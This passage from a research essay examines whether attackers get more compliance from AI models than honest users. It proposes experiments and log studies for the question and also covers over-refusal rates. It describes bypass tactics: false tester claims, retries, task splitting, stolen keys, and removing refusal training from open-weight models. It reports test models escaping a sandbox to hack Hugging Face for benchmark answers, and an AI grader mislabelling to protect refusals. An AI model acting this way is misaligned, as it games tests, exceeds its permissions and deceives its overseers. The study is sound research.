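A stolen API key could reduce refusals if it belonged to a customer with verified access. Anthropic reports that some groups have tried to reach restricted models through trusted access programmes, but describes no case in which a stolen key unlocked relaxed safeguards. Its rules now make it difficult to use a stolen key this way. API workspaces with Red Team or Specialized Access must have API keys turned off. Those with Defense Access may use only keys that expire within seven days, and from December 15, 2026 they can't use keys at all. OpenAI still accepts keys from approved projects, but requests to GPT-6 Cyber, its newest security model, must also come from an approved internet address.

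People who buy discounted access to Claude may be using a different model. Anthropic investigated one group that advertised such access, secretly sent its customers' requests to another model and stole their Anthropic logins. A buyer who never saw a refusal may therefore have been using another model, so claims on criminal forums about an unfiltered route are weak evidence about Claude unless someone has checked which model produced the answers.

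### Open-weight models and tests without safeguards

Some attackers don't need a commercial chatbot. They can run an open (or open-weight) model on their own computers, where no provider can inspect requests or close accounts. They can also remove its refusal training, as the experiments on refusal directions showed.

According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), which cites TechCrunch, some security researchers say the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. They may be right, especially if their employers allow only commercial products. But these attackers are using a different model, not persuading ChatGPT or Claude to help them. A defender who downloaded the same modified model would get the same help from it.

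Open-weight models also don't seem to fully replace commercial ones, since attackers still steal Claude keys and have attacked 30 companies in search of an unreleased model. But Anthropic sees only the attackers who want Claude, so its cases don't show how many others have switched to open-weight models.

Laboratory tests can cause a similar confusion when the developer has loosened the safeguards. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both set to refuse fewer cybersecurity requests. Shivam reported that the models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for the answers to a hacking benchmark. The incident is strong evidence of what the models can do, but it did not require anyone to bypass the public product's safeguards.

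## Tests that could separate the explanations

All the explanations fit the published cases reasonably well, so more cases of the same kind won't distinguish between them. But the explanations predict different refusal rates, and outside researchers could check some of those predictions without a provider's help.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it | Who holds the data |
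|---|---|---|---|
| Pretext | A false story makes refusal of the same request less likely, and a true one works equally well | Stories make no difference, or increase refusals | Outside researchers can test the effect; providers know how often attackers use stories |
| Persistence | Both groups have the same refusal rate on the first attempt, but attackers try more often | Attackers do better on the first attempt, or honest users retry just as often | Providers |
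| Task splitting | More projects get finished in small steps than in one request, whoever sends them | Splitting doesn't raise the share of finished projects | Outside researchers for the effect; providers for its use |
| System prompts and agent software | The same request fares differently when only the surrounding software changes | Refusal rates stay the same | Outside researchers with API access |
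| Access route | Identical requests fare differently by route, and attackers use the looser routes more | Routes have equal refusal rates, or both groups use them equally | Outside researchers for the rates; providers for the use |
| Over-refusal | Honest users' wording sets off alarms that attackers' wording for the same task doesn't | Both versions set off equally many alarms | Providers; security firms for their own staff |
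| Selective reporting | The apparent gap shrinks or reverses once failed attacks and satisfied defenders count | The gap is just as large in complete records | Providers |
| No real difference | Refusal rates are equal for the same task | A gap remains when the task is the same | Providers |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. The effects of pretext and persistence are easiest to tell apart on first attempts, because a pretext may help an attacker from the start, while persistence can help only on later attempts.

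### A crossed experiment

Outside researchers could give a current model the same security tasks many times and change the circumstances around them. The work would take place in a sandbox, a group of computers cut off from the internet. The provider's rules should allow every task, such as finding a flaw in supplied code or making a server's settings more secure. The researchers would vary five things:

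- Stated identity: none, an irrelevant one such as a gardener, or an authorised tester.
- System prompt: none, a general assistant or a security tool.
- Access route: chat app, API or coding tool, from accounts with and without verified access.
- Attempts: one, or up to five after a refusal. Some retries would repeat the same words, and others would use rewordings prepared in advance.
- Form: the whole project in one request, or separate steps in separate conversations.

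Testing these features in combination could show, for example, whether a claim to be a tester increases compliance more for small steps than for a whole project. Some combinations are impossible because a user can't replace the chat app's system prompt. The researchers would have to test system prompts through the API alone, where three identities, three prompts and two forms make 18 combinations. They could compare routes in a separate part of the experiment.

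Yang and colleagues came closest to this design with their invented conversation histories, but they didn't vary the access route or the user's claims. Their split version also still included the original request. A fairer test of what attackers do would put the steps in separate conversations that don't mention the whole project.

*SciIntBench* (2026) varied the user's intent in requests to break the norms of honest research. When the requests were blunt, many models refused misguided users more often than users who knowingly wanted a shortcut. Models also refused less often as the wording became more covert. These results resemble the complaint that models comply more often with hackers than with ordinary users, but they come from a different field, and the requests may have differed in more than intent.

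Trivial changes to a request can have a large effect on how often a model refuses it. In *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 refused no requests containing a list of forty digits without spaces, but refused 44 percent of those containing the same digits with spaces. The API labelled such refusals as cybersecurity blocks, although a list of digits is harmless. The versions of a request in a crossed experiment should therefore be identical, character for character, except for the feature being tested.

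The researchers should also send all versions at about the same time, because a model with the same name may behave differently a month later. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) warns that many updates happen without announcement. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) built a system that repeats an audit over time to catch such changes in refusals.

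Account history is harder to control. An account may get different treatment after it has sent fifty suspicious-looking requests. Randomly assigning the versions to many accounts would help, but the researchers would probably still need the provider's permission to keep those accounts open.

### What permitted tasks cost

If the tests use only permitted tasks, nobody has to produce or store a working attack tool, and the researchers can publish their prompts. Every refusal would also count as over-refusal.

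This experiment leaves out forbidden tasks, where false stories and repeated attempts may matter most. Models can also answer permitted questions so often that no tactic could raise the rate much. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, models answered 397 of 400 clearly benign questions even after an invented history of refusal. Researchers who used such questions might wrongly conclude that tactics don't work.

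The experiment needs tasks that are permitted but often refused. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) is a possible source. The researchers asked models to explain, demonstrate and exploit known flaws in 430 pieces of software. Three security experts rated how much work it would take to turn each demonstration into a usable attack, and the researchers used these ratings to separate safe requests from risky ones. Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but they also refused 28 to 62 percent of the safe ones.

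Those safe requests may not have been permitted, because a provider may forbid even a limited demonstration of a flaw. In more than one in six paired ratings, the experts disagreed about whether a demonstration was safe. A better test would use only tasks that the provider's published rules clearly allow and that every expert considers safe.

Researchers could check whether the safeguards and the scoring work by testing the model on a small set of requests it should refuse. Weidener and colleagues built such a set for biology by removing every defensive, diagnostic or medical purpose from requests about dangerous organisms. Their program looked for refusals in the first 600 characters of each answer. Researchers could stop the model at about that length, which would catch most refusals and leave little that an attacker could use.

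### Scoring the answers

Tests need to score refusal, usefulness and correctness separately. Yang and colleagues sorted answers into refusals by the model, limited help, full help and blocks by the provider, but they didn't check whether the help worked. Saebo and colleagues checked this for many of their tasks by running each submitted demonstration against vulnerable and repaired copies of the software. A genuine demonstration should work only on the vulnerable copy. Three open-weight models rarely refused, but they gave correct solutions to only 62 to 68 percent of the safe requests in the checked set.

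Knowing which safeguard produced each refusal would also help. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) distinguishes error messages, canned replies and refusals that the model writes itself, and attributes the first two to separate filters. Researchers can identify at least some blocks directly on the Claude API, because it marks the request as refused and returns no text.

Tests need a separate category for requests for clarification. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that models asked for clarification more often when users stated their identity, and counts these replies as "soft refusals". That label makes sense when the model's question is pointless, but a model that asks a tester about the limits of a contract may be doing what a careful colleague would do.

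Researchers should hide from the graders which version of a request produced each answer. Jordan used AI graders, hid from them which model or version had produced each answer, and never had a grader score a model made by the same company. In a security experiment, researchers would also have to remove from the answers any phrases that reveal the user's claim, such as "since you're authorised".

Graders shouldn't know how anyone will use their labels either. Lynch and colleagues asked AI judges whether a model had followed its instructions in 18 conversations where it had refused on ethical grounds. The correct label was "non-compliant". When the researchers told Claude Mythos Preview that this label would help train such refusals out of future models, it gave the wrong label 86 percent of the time. When they attached that consequence to the opposite label, the error rate was 17 percent.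 The conversations involved causes that Claude models tend to defend, so graders might mislabel routine security answers less often. But people should still check a sample of the labels. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), which tested 15 personas on 16 open models, relied on automatic detection without such a check and may have missed some refusals.

### How many prompts the experiment needs

Suppose the researchers want to detect a difference as large as the one Campbell and colleagues found, where models refused about 12 percent of prompts without a statement of authorisation and 22 percent of prompts with one. They accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. The usual formula for the number of independent answers per condition is

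*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.12 × 0.88 + 0.22 × 0.78) / (0.22 − 0.12)²

This gives just over 217, so they need 218.

Repeated answers to one prompt aren't independent, because some prompts almost always get a refusal and others almost never do. The within-prompt correlation measures this, from 0 if two answers to the same prompt are no more alike than answers to different prompts, to 1 if they always match. With *m* runs per prompt and a correlation of *r*, the researchers need 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* times as many answers as they would if all the answers were independent. With ten runs and a correlation of 0.5, they need 5.5 times as many, or about 1,200 answers from 120 prompts.

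| Runs per prompt | Prompts needed, correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 218 | 218 | 218 |
| 3 | 102 | 146 | 204 |
| 10 | 61 | 120 | 198 |

Adding new prompts usually helps more than repeating the same ones. If the correlation between repeated responses to the same prompt is 0.5, the test would need 109 prompts even with unlimited repeats. The true correlation could be higher, because Jordan found that few refused prompts got a mix of answers and refusals when resent. In Jordan's main experiment, 23 percent of the pairs of repeated final answers from GPT-5.6 Sol matched character for character.

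Researchers would need fewer prompts if they used the same ones in both conditions, because each prompt would serve as its own comparison. For example, 67 prompts with ten runs each would be enough if the prompts' refusal rates in the two conditions had a correlation of 0.5. Detecting an interaction, such as a 10-point difference between a pretext's effect on whole tasks and its effect on split tasks, would take roughly four times as many answers in total as detecting a 10-point effect of the pretext alone.

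### What audits of access routes have found

Outsiders have already run something close to the right test for only one of the explanations, access route. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts through the API and the chat interface within seconds of each other. They used new accounts, opened a fresh chat for every prompt and repeated each prompt five times. Across seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API.

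The tests covered general knowledge, reasoning, social bias and flattery, so they don't show whether refusals differ too. Wang and colleagues also couldn't confirm that a provider served exactly the same model through its chat app and its API. Adding publicly circulated copies of the chat apps' system prompts to API requests hardly changed the accuracy gap. A researcher therefore can't assume that an API test with a copied system prompt reproduces what chat users experience.

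In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) studied refusals and softened answers. In October 2025 they sent 100 statements on sensitive subjects to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 through both routes. They concluded that the web versions were consistently more restrictive, but the result depends heavily on who judged the answers.

| Judge | Gemini: web more restricted | Gemini: API more restricted | ChatGPT: web more restricted | ChatGPT: API more restricted |
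|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of the researchers | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

Chance could easily explain the differences in the first row, and the differences GPT-4o found aren't significant on a standard test for paired judgements either. Claude Haiku found a large gap for both chatbots. A fourth judge, a classifier the researchers had trained, found a large gap only for ChatGPT, where it flagged 86 percent of web answers and 26 percent of API answers. For Gemini, it flagged 89 percent of API answers and 78 percent of web answers. The inputs also differed slightly, because one instruction was in the system prompt on the API but in the user's message on the web. The researchers included no harmless statements for comparison.

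The group's earlier study, *There Is No War in Ba Sing Se*, found that DeepSeek softened its answers about 15 percent more often, in relative terms, when the researchers ran it on their own computers than when they used DeepSeek's API. So the route with fewer outside controls isn't always more permissive.

A refusal audit could combine the timing and fresh accounts that Wang and colleagues used with permitted security tasks and blind graders. It would be slow, since they sent at most 150 queries every three hours to avoid burdening the services. At that rate, collecting 1,200 answers for one condition would take a full day. Automated use of a chat app may also break the provider's terms.

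### A matched study of provider logs

A tactic's contribution to the compliance gap between attackers and honest users depends on how much it changes compliance and how often each group uses it. An experiment can measure the effect on compliance, but only providers know how often each group uses the tactic. Suppose a claim to be an authorised tester raises compliance by 10 percentage points for anyone who makes it. If 60 percent of attackers' requests and 20 percent of honest users' requests include the claim, it adds 4 points to the gap (10 × 0.4), but it adds nothing if both groups make it equally often.

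A log study would include every flagged misuse attempt in a fixed period, including the failed attempts that would otherwise be left out. But classifiers often block the requests they flag, so counting only flagged attempts would understate attackers' success rate. Reviewers would therefore also need to search a random sample of unflagged security requests for attackers the classifiers missed.

Each attacker's request would then need a partner, a legitimate request for the same task sent to the same model at about the same time. Researchers could tighten the match in stages:

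1. Match the task. If the gap disappears, the two groups were simply asking for different things.
2. Match the access route and the level of verified access. A drop at this stage points to access route.
3. Compare only first attempts. If attackers' advantage disappears, persistence was probably responsible.
4. Match the wording, the conversation and the system prompt. A drop here points to pretext, task splitting or agent software.

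If researchers matched the wording from the start, they would remove the effect of any disguise before they could measure it. The order of the other stages may also affect how much each seems to explain, so researchers should try several orders.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, showed that part of this can be done. To find out whether a refusal makes people leave, he searched two public collections of chatbot conversations for near-identical prompts that the same model had sometimes refused and sometimes answered. In 7 of the 13 sets of conversations with enough data, a refusal reduced the share of users who sent another message by about 3 to 17 percentage points. This supports half of the persistence explanation, that many people give up after a refusal.

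In one set of conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo, many people kept trying after a refusal. Of the non-empty messages they sent after a refusal, 78 percent repeated or escalated the request. Jailbreak-style tactics appeared in 17 percent, compared with 5 percent after an answer. Empty messages, which made the model try again, accounted for 41 percent of all their follow-ups. But these people weren't necessarily attackers. Kireyev had selected prompts with a raised score from a content-moderation tool, and his examples from another model include a request for a violent gangster speech.

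His study also shows two problems with using logs. For one model, refusals seemed to reduce further messages by 21 points, but the estimate fell to 3 points after he adjusted for the content of the prompts. Log studies should also count people as well as requests. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo set, accounting for repeated users made the margin of error about 6.5 times as wide. By that measure, nearly 30,000 conversations provided about as much information as 700 independent ones.

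Security experts would also have to check automatically matched requests, because software can pair requests for different tasks. Kireyev's software, for example, paired a request for something to say while cursing at neighbours with one for something to say while destroying someone's house.

### Intent, privacy and outside access

Deciding who is an attacker is the hardest part of a log study. If reviewers label people as attackers because Claude wrote malware for them, every attacker in the study will have succeeded. The risk score that Guru and colleagues gave to banned accounts has this problem because it counts how much the model contributed to the harm, along with the actual or potential impact.

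To identify attackers, reviewers need evidence that would exist even if the model had refused every request, such as a stolen API key, or a payment method or internet address already linked to a criminal group. They could also ask the target whether it had authorised a test. Victims' reports are less suitable because they usually follow a successful attack. The reviewers should not see the model's answers or any later messages that reveal them, such as a complaint that the code didn't run.

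Researchers would need to check honest users as carefully as attackers. People in verified access programmes are the easiest to identify, but they work under looser safeguards, so they can't represent testers without approval. Many accounts will remain ambiguous, so the researchers could report two results, one counting all of those accounts as attackers and the other counting them all as honest.

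The logs would contain stolen data, clients' unfixed security flaws and the private conversations of people who did nothing wrong, so reviewers could work inside the provider's systems and publish only totals. Kireyev reported results mainly for large groups, with at least 500 refused and 1,500 answered conversations in each set he analysed closely. He released labels and scores without the original text. Reviewers would have no records to study for customers with zero data retention.

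Outside evaluators have tested models and safeguards before release, but that doesn't require access to customers' conversations. Guru and colleagues shared some of their results with Verizon for its 2026 report on data breaches. They describe sharing findings and technical indicators with partners, but a log study would need much more. Outsiders do not appear to have had request-level records of both attackers and honest users, including refusals, for any published study. Until they do, only the providers can find out whether attackers get more help overall, though outsiders can still measure the effects of the tactics.
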